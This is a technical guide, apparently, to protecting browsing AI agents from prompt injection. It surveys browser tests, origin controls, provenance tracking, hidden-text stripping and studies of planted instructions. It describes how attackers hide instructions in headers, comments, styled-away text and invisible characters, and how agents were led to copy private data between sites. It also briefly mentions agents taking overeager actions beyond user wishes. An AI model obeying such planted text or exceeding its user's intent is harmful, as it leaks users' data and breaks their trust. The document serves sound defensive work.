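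3. Chrome puts a relevant origin in the read-only set or the read-writable set. The agent can read pages from both, but can click and type only on read-writable origins.
4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including advertisements and other frames from unrelated sites embedded in a permitted page.

In the bookkeeper's case, the agent might read three suppliers' sites and place an order on the firm's purchasing site. It could read all four sites but write only to the purchasing site. A planted instruction on a supplier's page might deceive the planner, but the agent couldn't type the firm's data into the thief's site unless the gating function approved it.

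Chrome also limits model-generated addresses to known, public ones. This protects against data hidden in a query much as OpenAI's rule does, but a thief can still learn something from which public pages the agent chooses.

The first version of Agent Origin Sets was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks, because a gating function that is too strict interrupts legitimate work.

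The gating function for new sites is based on a language model, so it can make mistakes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. A thief can choose a host name that sounds relevant, and look-alike names fooled gpt-4o in some of Rahman and Kim's tests. Even when the function approves the right site, the agent could post private data there where a stranger can read it, as it could with a domain allowlist.

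### Tests of agentic browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They built harmless test sites on two domains and checked what each agent could read and do. In one test, they embedded a frame from one domain in a page from the other. In another, they asked the agent to follow a page's instructions, to see whether it would act on the page's text at all.

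| Agent | Read frames from other sites | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

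An agent that can read frames and type text can carry data from one site to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this in Atlas's Agent Mode, both from an embedded frame to the outer page and from the outer page to the frame. An attack by the frame is more worrying, because a malicious advertisement could steal data from the page around it. Stealing data from a frame is harder for the outer page, because sites with sensitive pages usually restrict how other sites can embed them.

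Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the same preconditions in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but did not get a planted instruction to work. The agents refused because of their training, and the researchers did not try to develop a sophisticated attack. So the separation between sites in these browsers was only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete injection attack.

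Parker wrote that Chrome didn't yet enforce the read-only set, the part of the design meant to hide unrelated frames. The result for Chrome is consistent with this, since Gemini read frames from other sites a few weeks later.

Some agents could read more than a human visitor could. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome read text in password fields, which a browser displays as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts inside a page, including in frames from other sites. Edge refused to read frames but freely read other open tabs. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer mainly because their agents couldn't act on pages, so they would be little use for tasks such as placing an order.

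The tests show what was possible but don't measure how often attacks succeed. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured that rate in June with five agentic browsers. An agent first did a task on a page containing private data, such as a bank account or an inbox, and then did a task on a different site where an attacker had planted an instruction to copy the data to that site. Most of the pages were synthetic, and the researchers counted a leak only if the copied text exactly matched the target.

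Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of 150 runs. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running on GPT-5.4, leaked at rates from 3% to 100% under hand-written attacks, depending on which two kinds of site were paired. Leaks were most frequent on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the entire page. When another model refined the attacks, the lowest rate for BrowserOS rose from 3% to 31%. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the rates vary so much that a result for one pair of sites can be misleading.

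BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. The researchers embedded a frame from one site in a page from another, then asked the agent to summarise everything on the page and enter the summary in a text box. It copied the frame's private data into the outer page every time. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no planted instruction, it never leaked data.

Wang and colleagues then built SOPGuard, which tracks provenance for the agent:

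1. When the agent reads a page, software labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the model writes new text from that data, the text keeps the labels.
3. Before the agent enters text on a page, the software compares the labels with the page's origin.
4. If they differ, the software stops and asks the user to approve the transfer.

In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero and made tasks take about 2% to 6% longer. Its effect on the agent's usefulness wasn't statistically significant. But under the study's definition, a transfer that the user approves doesn't violate the policy, so the zero leak rate shows that the software catches the transfers but doesn't show that a hurried user would refuse the harmful ones.

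### Asking the user

The warnings in OpenAI's rule and in SOPGuard both depend on the user's judgement. Users pay less attention as prompts multiply, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research in which users didn't reliably notice browser warnings or act on them. The 93% approval rate among Claude Code users is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most requests are presumably harmless and a careful person would approve them too.

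One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent work freely within fixed limits on file and network access. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Interrupting works only if they notice that something has gone wrong. It can stop an agent from deleting a second folder, but a leak takes a fraction of a second, and stopping the agent afterward can't recover a stolen key.

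Another option is to let a model answer the permission prompts. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. These figures don't cover attacks that use planted instructions, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many data thefts auto mode would miss. Anthropic treats auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

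A prompt is more useful if it's rare and gives the user something specific to judge. OpenAI's prompt shows the information the agent is about to send. Chrome's agent asks before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, and it is meant to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message. A bookkeeper can recognise an access key in an address, or an order that nobody requested, but may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar host is safe.

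### Giving up live pages

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode replaces live browsing with saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. In the formula above, the number of requests that reach the thief is therefore zero, and the agent's choice of page reveals nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

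The mode severely limits anyone who needs current information, because pages may be stale or unavailable, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. It also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and limits images. The bookkeeper could use it to read an old article about invoicing, but not to compare today's prices or place an order. OpenAI designed the mode for a small group of people who need more protection, such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

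Data can still leak despite Lockdown Mode. The mode doesn't affect Codex, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. In a company workspace, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to let an app write data only if they are confident that no attacker can see the result. Instructions planted in an uploaded file or a saved page can still distort ChatGPT's answer.

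A flaw in ChatGPT's preview of HTML pages let data out despite Lockdown Mode until OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

### Comparison with a fixed list

The controls differ in what data a thief can still receive, which legitimate tasks they interrupt, and who has to do the work. The table assumes each control works as designed.

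| Control | What a thief can still receive | What breaks | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed domain list | Whatever the agent can send through a listed host | Every site that nobody listed | The firm builds and maintains the list |
| Addresses already public | The agent's choice among the thief's public pages | New, private and personalised pages trigger warnings | The provider runs a web crawler |
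| Addresses from the user or a search | The agent's choice among the thief's pages in search results | The agent can't follow links inside pages | The developer records where each address came from |
| Agent Origin Sets | Text posted on an approved site where the thief can read it, and the choice among public pages | Sites that the gating function wrongly rejects | The browser maker builds and tunes the gate |
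| Origin labels with approval (SOPGuard) | Transfers that the user wrongly approves | Tasks pause whenever data moves between sites | The browser maker tracks the data, and the user answers prompts |
| Lockdown Mode | Nothing through browsing, but possibly data through connected apps | Live pages, Agent Mode and Deep Research | The user changes one setting, or an administrator sets up a role |

For an agent with a narrow, predictable job, a fixed list is still the better choice. The invoice agent that needs two hosts gains nothing from permission to read the whole public web. If no stranger can receive data at any listed host, the list also blocks the small leaks that the address rules allow.

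For an agent that only reads the web, the address rules give up a little safety for far more access. Anthropic's rule is easier for a small developer to copy because it needs no index. A limit on requests keeps long secrets safe, but a short code or a yes-or-no fact can still leak, so the agent shouldn't have either in its context while it browses. An agent that fills in forms also needs limits on where it can type, and these are newer and less tested.

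A firm can also separate browsing from private data. Anthropic advises developers to use its web_fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. The bookkeeper could have one agent compare accounting programs in a new session, with no access to the firm's files, email or stored memories, so that it has no secrets to leak. The bookkeeper could then give the results to the agent that handles the accounts. That agent shouldn't have open web access, because the results may contain instructions planted by one of the sites.

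## What should be removed from a page before the model reads it?

An agent that browses the open web reads text written by strangers, even if its requests are restricted. Metadata stripping reduces how much of that text reaches the model. To decide what to strip, a developer needs to know where people plant instructions and which of those places a human visitor can see.

### Where planted instructions sit

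Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. After discarding pages that only quoted the phrases, such as tutorials and news stories, they had 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

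| Place | Instances | Share | Share without headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51.3% | – |
| Page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 29.9% | 61.4% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% | 26.6% |
| Comments | 675 | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| Meta tags and titles | 221 | 1.4% | 2.9% |

About 70% of the instructions were outside the part of the page that a browser displays. Cleaning only titles and meta tags would remove 1.4% of all the instructions. Cleaning comments and structured data as well would raise the total to 18.8%, and also keeping out headers would raise it to 70.1%.

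The rest were in ordinary page elements, and most of those were hidden too. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions had disappeared and 86 were on pages that no longer loaded. Of the 2,939 they could still check, styling hid 2,703 (92%) and visitors could see 236.

Many fetchers never pass headers to the model. For agents that use such a fetcher, the last column of the table is the better guide. With headers excluded, most planted instructions are in page elements, which are the hardest part to clean.

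### How far to trust the counts

Only 13 of these instructions were attempts to steal data, nine by asking for the system prompt and four by asking for secrets. The largest group, with 8,894 instances, was meant to make an AI system produce garbage or fail in some other way. Thousands more told crawlers not to reuse a site's content or were meant to expose automated visitors. Two header names, `X-AI` and `X-LLM`, account for 96% of the header total, so much of it reflects a trend among site owners.

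Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, which misses instructions that are reworded, encoded or in other languages, so they call their total a lower bound. They accepted every match in a header as genuine but checked the matches in page bodies, which may inflate the headers' share. In Common Crawl alone, headers held about 45% of the instances.

GitHub offers better evidence about attackers who want an agent's secrets, because many agents there hold access tokens. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched for hidden text instead of set phrases. They checked the READMEs (introductory pages) of two million popular software projects and found text aimed at AI systems in 107, 105 of which had it in an HTML comment. They also searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, but only for text hidden in HTML comments, and found 43 attacks,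 19 of which tried to steal secrets.

The usual hiding place for instructions depends on the site, so an agent that reads many sites needs a procedure that covers all of them. GitHub strips inline styles from what its users post, which leaves few ways to hide text there other than comments. On the wider web, comments held only 4.4% of the instructions.

### Removing tags and removing hidden text

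A simple tag remover deletes a page's HTML tags and keeps the words between them, including words that a style rule hides from visitors. This is how white-on-white text got through the extractor in Saxton's test. Removing the tags also removes the evidence that the text was hidden. The models that Khodayari's team tested followed planted instructions most often in plain text.

A program can read the words in a page element through either of two browser properties, `textContent` and `innerText`. `textContent` returns all of them. According to MDN's *HTMLElement*, a reference page for web developers, `innerText` approximates what a visitor would get by selecting and copying the text, so it leaves out a paragraph styled `display:none`. But if the element being read is itself hidden, `innerText` returns the same words as `textContent`. A stripper that reads a page element by element can therefore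 collect hidden text that it should drop. Reading the page body as a whole avoids this, as does checking that each element is visible before reading it.

Even with that repair, `innerText` keeps words that nobody can see. The HTML standard counts an element as rendered if it has a place in the page's layout, whether or not a visitor can see it. The *getter tests* for Cobalt, a Google browser project, require `innerText` to return text with zero opacity. zalan (2022) argued in the bug report *HTMLElement.innerText should return the content of a clipped box* that WebKit, Safari's engine, was wrong to leave out text in a clipped box.

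A stripping tool therefore needs its own visibility checks. In September 2025, *Filter out hidden text when sanitizing text extraction results* (Hsieh, 2025) added a filter for hidden text to WebKit's text extraction.

### A stripping procedure

Style sheets determine much of what a visitor sees, so the procedure starts with the page loaded in a browser. That browser should have no logins or private files, and its traffic should go through the egress proxy, because loading a page also loads its images and scripts. The software then works through these steps:

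1. Keep the response headers out of the context.
2. Drop scripts, comments, meta tags and structured data.
3. Remove elements that a visitor cannot see.
4. Remove invisible Unicode characters.
5. Decide what to do with alt text, accessibility labels and the title.
6. Cap the length of each part.
7. Label the text with its source.
8. Record what the earlier steps dropped.

The style sheets have to stay until step 3 is finished. If the software deletes them first, white text loses its colour rule and turns black, so the check finds nothing hidden.

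In step 1, the software can still use the headers itself, for example to follow a redirect, but it should be careful about passing any of them to the model. The fetch tool described in OpenClaw's *Web fetch* gives the model the page's content type, cut to 256 characters. The site's server chooses that text, so a stricter tool would pass on only values it recognises, such as `text/html`.

Some tasks need a page's structured data, which is where a shop may put its prices. The software can extract a price and pass it to the model only if it is a number, and it can check dates in the same way. It should treat free-text fields, such as product descriptions, like any other hidden text.

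### Signals of hidden text

For step 3, a developer can start with the signals Khodayari's team used. The last column lists ordinary content that each signal would also catch.

| How the page hides text | Signal | Instances | Ordinary content with the same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off display | `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | 281 | Closed menus and folded sections |
| Shrinks the element | Width or height of 1 pixel or less | 851 | Text meant for screen readers |
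| Clips the element | `clip` or `clip-path` in its style | 108 | Text meant for screen readers |
| Shrinks the letters | Font size of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | Very little |
| Matches the background | Contrast ratio below 4.5 | 2,397 | Pale captions and footnotes |
| Makes the text transparent | Opacity of 0 | 20 | Text that fades in |
| Moves it off the page | Large negative offset | 20 | Text meant for screen readers |
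| Puts it outside the window | Position compared with the visible area | 1,802 | Everything below the first screen |
| Covers it | Another element on top at the same point | 1,860 | Text under a cookie notice |
| Puts it behind other layers | Negative `z-index` | 29 | Decorative backgrounds |

These counts add up to 8,726 for 2,703 hidden instructions, an average of about 3.2 signals each. A stripper that misses one signal will therefore often catch the text through another, but one that checks only the first row would find about a tenth of the instructions.

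The researchers applied these signals only to text that already contained a suspicious phrase, so a signal that also matched ordinary text did little harm. A stripper applies them to every sentence on the page, which makes some of them too broad.

The contrast ratio compares the luminance (relative brightness) of the text and its background:

contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

*L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. White text on white has a ratio of 1, and black text on white has a ratio of 21. The study's limit of 4.5 is the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, so it catches text that is hard to read as well as text that is invisible. Mid-grey text on white (`#999999`) has a ratio of about 2.8, so the filter would remove it even though most visitors can read it. A limit nearer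 1.5 would keep that text and still catch text that almost matches its background. The developer should test any limit on pages that the agent reads.

Window position is a worse guide, because most of a long article starts outside the window. The stripper should remove only elements that lie outside the whole area a visitor can scroll to. Before testing whether something covers an element's text, it has to scroll to the element and close any cookie notice.

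Current tools cover different parts of the table. OpenClaw runs no JavaScript and removes text hidden by inline styles it recognises, including transforms that shrink text to nothing. Text hidden by a separate style sheet may remain unless OpenClaw's article extractor happens to drop it. Another fetch tool, servo-fetch, has a built-in browser engine and checks for zero opacity and clipping, which its accessibility library doesn't report. A page's scripts could tamper with the browser functions this check uses, so servo-fetch saves its own copies of them first.

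### Invisible characters

Unicode includes characters that display nothing. They can sit inside a visible paragraph, where no style check will find them. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested instructions hidden in zero-width characters. Cleaning the HTML only lowered the attack success rate from 23.2% to 23.0%, while normalising the Unicode and stripping control characters reduced it to 7.8%.

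In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) recommends removing the invisible characters in the Tags block (U+E0000 to U+E007F), which mirror ordinary keyboard characters, and suspicious runs of zero-width characters, but warns against deleting every zero-width character. Indic scripts and combined emoji need some of them.

Most invisible characters are there for a good reason. Nakibly and Babo found them in 1,777 of the two million READMEs and decoded every case by hand. Nearly all were parts of emoji and flags, Persian or Arabic spelling, or leftovers from copying and pasting. Only one contained an instruction for an agent reading the page. A filter can allow a short list of valid sequences, such as the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which use characters from the Tags block.

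No list of invisible characters will be complete. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) lists 130 of 235 control and format characters as invisible, based on how they displayed in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, but cautions that visibility depends on the program. Hidden data can also be stored in variation selectors, which choose between versions of a symbol and belong to neither of those Unicode categories. A developer can delete far more invisible characters if the agent reads only English than if it also reads Hindi and Persian, which need some of them.

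Removal should come before any search for suspicious phrases. Zeph's *Untrusted Content Isolation* describes an open-source agent that checks outside text against 17 patterns and flags any matches. Zeph's developers list zero-width characters as a known gap, because one inside a word prevents a match.

### Alt text, labels and titles

An agent that summarises an article can usually do without alt text and accessibility labels, but one that operates a page may need the labels, because a button that shows only an icon has no other name. The software can then keep the labels on buttons and form fields, limit each to a few words and drop the rest.

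The developer has to specify explicitly what to remove. Guo and Wei's HTML cleaner reduced the success rate of attacks in alt text from 27.8% to 11.1%, but barely changed the rate for attacks in accessibility labels (9.6% to 9.3%).

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, point out that visitors pay little attention to the end of a long title. The software can cut the title short or replace it with the page's visible main heading.

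### Length caps, source labels and records

Length caps limit how much of a stranger's text reaches the model. OpenClaw downloads at most 750,000 bytes of a page by default and returns at most 20,000 characters, with no more than 256 for the title. Developers can set a similar limit for Anthropic's web_fetch tool, though that limit is approximate.

The download limit has to apply before stripping, but the reading limit works better after it. Zeph cuts text to 64 KiB before cleaning it, so hidden text at the top of a page can displace part of the article. OpenClaw saves the text beyond its limit in a file that the agent can open later. A developer who copies this design should strip the saved text as well.

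The markers that step 7 puts around the text help only a little at best, as Lan and colleagues' test of delimiters showed. A page may also contain a copy of the closing marker, which could make the text after it look like part of the conversation. Zeph alters any copies of its markers it finds in a page, and Koide's team puts unpredictable identifiers in its markers so a page's author can't guess them.

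Some HTML cleaners can produce the record for step 8. For example, turbohtml returns an entry for each element or attribute it removes. The software should store these entries where the agent can't read them, because an entry that quotes the removed words would expose the model to them.

Khodayari's team suggests that hidden text could itself serve as a warning sign, but it would be a poor one on GitHub. Of the two million READMEs, 102,355 contained hidden text, and only 107 of those had text aimed at AI systems. That is about 960 warnings for each real case, and most of the real cases weren't attacks. A record of the hidden text is more useful after a suspected leak, when an investigator wants to know what a page contained.

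### One page, before and after

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to read a short page about invoices. In this invented example, the name of a fruit stands for each piece of text that a visitor wouldn't see:

```
Response header:  X-AI: APPLE

<title>Invoice terms explained</title>
<meta name="description" content="PEAR">
<script type="application/ld+json">{"headline": "PLUM"}</script>
<!-- FIG -->
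<h1>Invoice terms explained</h1>
<p>"Net 30" means that payment is due within 30 days.</p>
<p style="display:none">LIME</p>
<p class="fine">GRAPE</p>
<img src="calendar.png" alt="MANGO">
<p>Send the invoice on the day you finish the work.‹KIWI›</p>
```

A separate style sheet makes text in the class `fine` white and one pixel high, on a white page. The angle brackets around KIWI show that the word is written in invisible characters. The table compares the full procedure with two simpler methods: a tag remover that also skips scripts and comments, and the browser's `innerText` for the page body.

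| Hidden text | Tag remover | `innerText` | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPLE, PEAR, PLUM, FIG | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| LIME | Kept | Gone | Gone |
| GRAPE | Kept | Kept | Gone |
| KIWI | Kept | Kept | Gone |
| MANGO | Gone | Gone | Gone, because the task is only to read |

After the full procedure, the model receives this:

```
Start of web page from invoices.example (outside text, not instructions)
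Title: Invoice terms explained
"Net 30" means that payment is due within 30 days.
Send the invoice on the day you finish the work.
End of web page
```

The record has eight entries, one for each fruit. The entry for GRAPE lists two reasons, a font size of one pixel and a contrast ratio of 1.

The procedure would keep visible instructions, such as the 236 in the web study. Stripping HTML also misses two other places that Koide and colleagues list. Words inside an image can reach a model that reads screenshots. The page's address can also contain words, so the label in the example gives only the host, while the software keeps the full address.

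### Link previews and search snippets

A link preview is almost entirely text that the procedure drops or shortens, and many of the meta-tag instructions in the web study were in Open Graph tags. A developer can leave previews out of the context and give the model only the host name. If the agent needs to know what a link is about, the software can run the whole procedure on the linked page and use the first visible sentences.

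A search snippet is plain text that may come from the page's body or its meta description. It doesn't include the page's layout, so the agent's software has to fetch the page to check whether a visitor would see the text. Without fetching the page, the software can still remove invisible characters, cap the snippet's length and label its source. In *Hardening AI Web Agents*, the company behind the web agent Tabstack says it labels search results with the same external-content tags it puts around fetched pages.

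## How much does removing hidden content help, and what does it cost?

In the most direct test so far, removing hidden content roughly halved the success rate of planted instructions. The benefit in practice depends on how many attackers hide their text, because stripping doesn't remove visible text. Stripping has little downside when an agent only reads pages, but more when it has to click buttons and fill in forms.

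### The same attacks with and without cleaning

Guo and Wei built 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. They planted instructions in hidden spans of text, off-screen text, alt text, accessibility labels and invisible characters. For each question, a search program retrieved a few relevant passages and a model answered from them. An attack succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction.

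Averaged over the five hiding places, cleaning the HTML reduced the success rate from 24.9% to 13.1%. It worked best on off-screen text (30.1% to 9.8%) and hidden spans (34.0% to 12.3%). It had almost no effect on invisible characters, which need a separate Unicode filter. The published success rates don't cover the two filters together. Taking the lower of the two rates for each hiding place gives an average of about 10%, assuming the filters don't interfere with each other. When Guo and Wei also made the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, the average fell to 4.7%.

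Many attacks still succeeded after cleaning, probably because about half of the pages had a visible version of the instruction. Commands in ordinary body text made up 49% of the failures that remained after the defences were applied. The average would have been different with a different mix of pages.

Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real blog posts, documentation pages and forum threads, first with the original attacks and then with a set adapted to get past defences:

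| Attacks | No cleaning | HTML cleaned | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7% | 12.0% | 4.3% |
| Adapted | 28.9% | 15.8% | 5.4% |

Cleaning the HTML cut the success rate by 47% for the original attacks and by nearly as much, 45%, for the adapted ones. But the tests used old models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B, and counted any obedience to a planted instruction as a success, not only leaks of private data.

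### An estimate from eight hiding methods

Verma and Yadav asked two models to summarise about 140 pages containing hidden instructions (*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, 2025). Each page used one of eight hiding methods, chosen at random. The instructions were mostly harmless, such as a request to write like a pirate, and the researchers read each summary to see whether the model had followed them. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B on 22 (16%).

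Both models received the page's full HTML as well as its visible text, so the experiment didn't test stripping. The counts by method still allow a rough estimate of its effect:

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta description | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Text with zero opacity | 10 | 9 |
| Script | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 22 |

Software that dropped meta tags, comments and scripts would have prevented 31 of Llama's 41 failures and 13 of Gemma's 22. Attacks would then have succeeded about 7% of the time against Llama and 6% against Gemma. The remaining successful attacks all used zero-opacity text, which a browser's `innerText` property keeps. Software that also checked opacity would have removed those instructions.

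This estimate is uncertain. The text of the paper doesn't give the number of pages that used each method, so the counts don't show whether comments work better than transparent text or just appeared on more pages. The four methods missing from the table, which include alt text and accessibility labels, apparently never succeeded, but it isn't clear how often the researchers tried them. Both models are also well behind current ones.

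The estimate also assumes that a model would treat the transparent text the same way after the rest of the HTML was removed. A larger experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

### Why plain text can make things worse

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions from their survey of the web, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total, and checked each answer by hand.

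| Format | What the model receives | Followed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words left after software removes the HTML tags | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and scripts | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The page's code and its response headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

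Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The rates for the other groups were between 2.4% and 3.4%.

Many of the HTML and raw-response runs failed because the page was too long for the model, but these failures explain little of the difference in obedience. Among the runs that produced an answer, the obedience rate was still only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

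Khodayari's team attributes the result to the information lost when software strips HTML tags. The markup shows when a sentence is in a comment or hidden by a style, which may make a model less likely to act on it. Once software flattens the page to plain text, the same sentence looks like part of the article.

The experiment can't rule out other explanations. HTML is much longer than plain text, so the instruction makes up a smaller part of what the model reads. The snapshot is shorter, but it may have left out some of the hidden text.

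The formats also didn't contain the same instructions. Only the raw response includes headers, so an instruction in a header never reached the plain text. Headers held about half of all the instances in the survey, but the researchers don't report how many of the 100 test instructions came from there. If *s* is the share of instructions that survived into the plain text, the rate for those instructions was:

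3.9% / *s*

If half of the planted instructions survived in the plain text, models followed 7.8% of the ones they could read. Models therefore followed planted instructions most often when given plain text, even though it probably contained the fewest.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by checking that each planted instruction appeared in every format. It tested whether models could detect an attack, not whether they would refuse to obey it. When pages were in Markdown, a simple text format, detection of three kinds of attack fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points. The strongest general model tested, GPT-6 Astra, did almost equally well in every format, so page format may matter less as models improve.

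A developer should check which content is visible before flattening the page to plain text. It still helps to keep headings and other marks that separate the site's own words from visitors' comments.

### How many planted instructions are hidden?

Stripping would be very effective if attackers hid nearly all their instructions. Two large collections give opposite impressions:

| Collection | Share of instructions in hidden places | Why the figure may mislead |
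|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues' web survey | Nearly 88% | The search looked for known phrases, and few of the instructions were attempts at theft |
| Chen and colleagues' benchmark | About 8% | The researchers moved or dropped instructions that didn't show up in a screenshot |

Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, built a benchmark of 38,675 pages with planted instructions. Most of the pages were drawn from those a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. About 86% of the instructions are in paragraphs, users' posts, shared documents or messages. The rest are in places such as comments, structured data and form fields that visitors can't see.

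The benchmark's selection rule makes hidden text look rarer than it is, so its 8% figure isn't an estimate of how common hidden text is on the web. The survey's 88% figure isn't a good guide to data theft either. Still, the collections show that instructions aimed at agents appear in both hidden and visible text, and that a developer who tests only hidden text will miss many of them.

Attackers who can test and revise their instructions can also respond to stripping by moving hidden text into view. The instructions Chen and colleagues found worked on only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks across seven models when left unchanged. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise the wording, formatting or position of each instruction, with up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five models.

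Forcing an attacker to use visible text still helps somewhat, because a visitor might notice the text and a moderator might delete it. This deterrent is strongest on busy sites the attacker doesn't own and weak on the attacker's own site, which may have no human visitors.

### Other instructions that stripping misses

A website can send one page to people and another to agents, a practice called cloaking. Khodayari and colleagues note that their survey would miss cloaked instructions. Stripping would still remove hidden text from the agent's page, but an attacker who uses cloaking can put the instruction in visible text, since people are sent a different page.

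*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes computer-use agents that receive only a screenshot at each step, so there is no page text to clean. A screenshot excludes HTML comments and meta tags, but it includes words in images and text too pale for most people to notice.

A model that is better at reading images can be easier to attack through a screenshot. Koide and colleagues planted instructions in imitation phishing pages and asked models whether each page was a scam. Hidden text generally worked better than faint text or text in images, but models that were better at reading images were also more likely to pick up the faint instructions.

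Fonts can also defeat a visibility check. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, describes fonts that display one set of characters while a text extractor reads another. The check keeps the text because it is visible, but the person and the model read different words. Comparing the extracted text with the words that image-recognition software finds on the page could expose the difference, though this would take more processing.

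### Removing text by who wrote it

A shop's product page may contain visible reviews by strangers, and a visibility check keeps them all. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, instead remove text according to its origin:

1. Software works down the page's structure from the top and looks for signs of who wrote each part, such as a heading that reads "Reviews".
2. When it finds a part written by users, outside sellers or advertisers, it labels everything inside without reading further.
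3. It removes labelled parts that the task doesn't need.
4. If the task does need them, the agent can read them but can't click or type there.

The software also disables buttons and links that have nothing to do with the task. In the main tests, the attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent completed 26.6% of its ordinary tasks with the defence and 29.9% without it. A fake review can still persuade an agent to buy the wrong product, because reading reviews is part of that task.

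In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace strangers' text with a placeholder such as "user comment". If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it queries a separate model. That model can reply only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't pass on an instruction in words. No attack succeeded in a strengthened version of a standard benchmark, and tasks cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much.

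This protection depends on the site's owner being honest. In the bookkeeper's case, the thief owns the whole article, so the software would have no stranger's text to mask. An instruction in a visible paragraph would get past both this method and stripping.

Filters that search for suspicious wording can check visible text on any site, but their results are mixed. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), a keyword filter reduced how often one model obeyed planted instructions from 92.4% to 15.2% and kept all the legitimate text. A trained classifier reduced it to 22.4% but also removed about 7% of the legitimate text, including technical passages.

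Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier that blocks a whole page when it detects an attack. It caught 94.5% of the original attack pages, but it reduced the automated attacker's success rate only from 93.6% to 84.2%. It also blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

### Costs in time and missing text

Cleaning HTML is fast. Guo and Wei's HTML cleaner added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and their Unicode filter added 5. With both filters on, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points.

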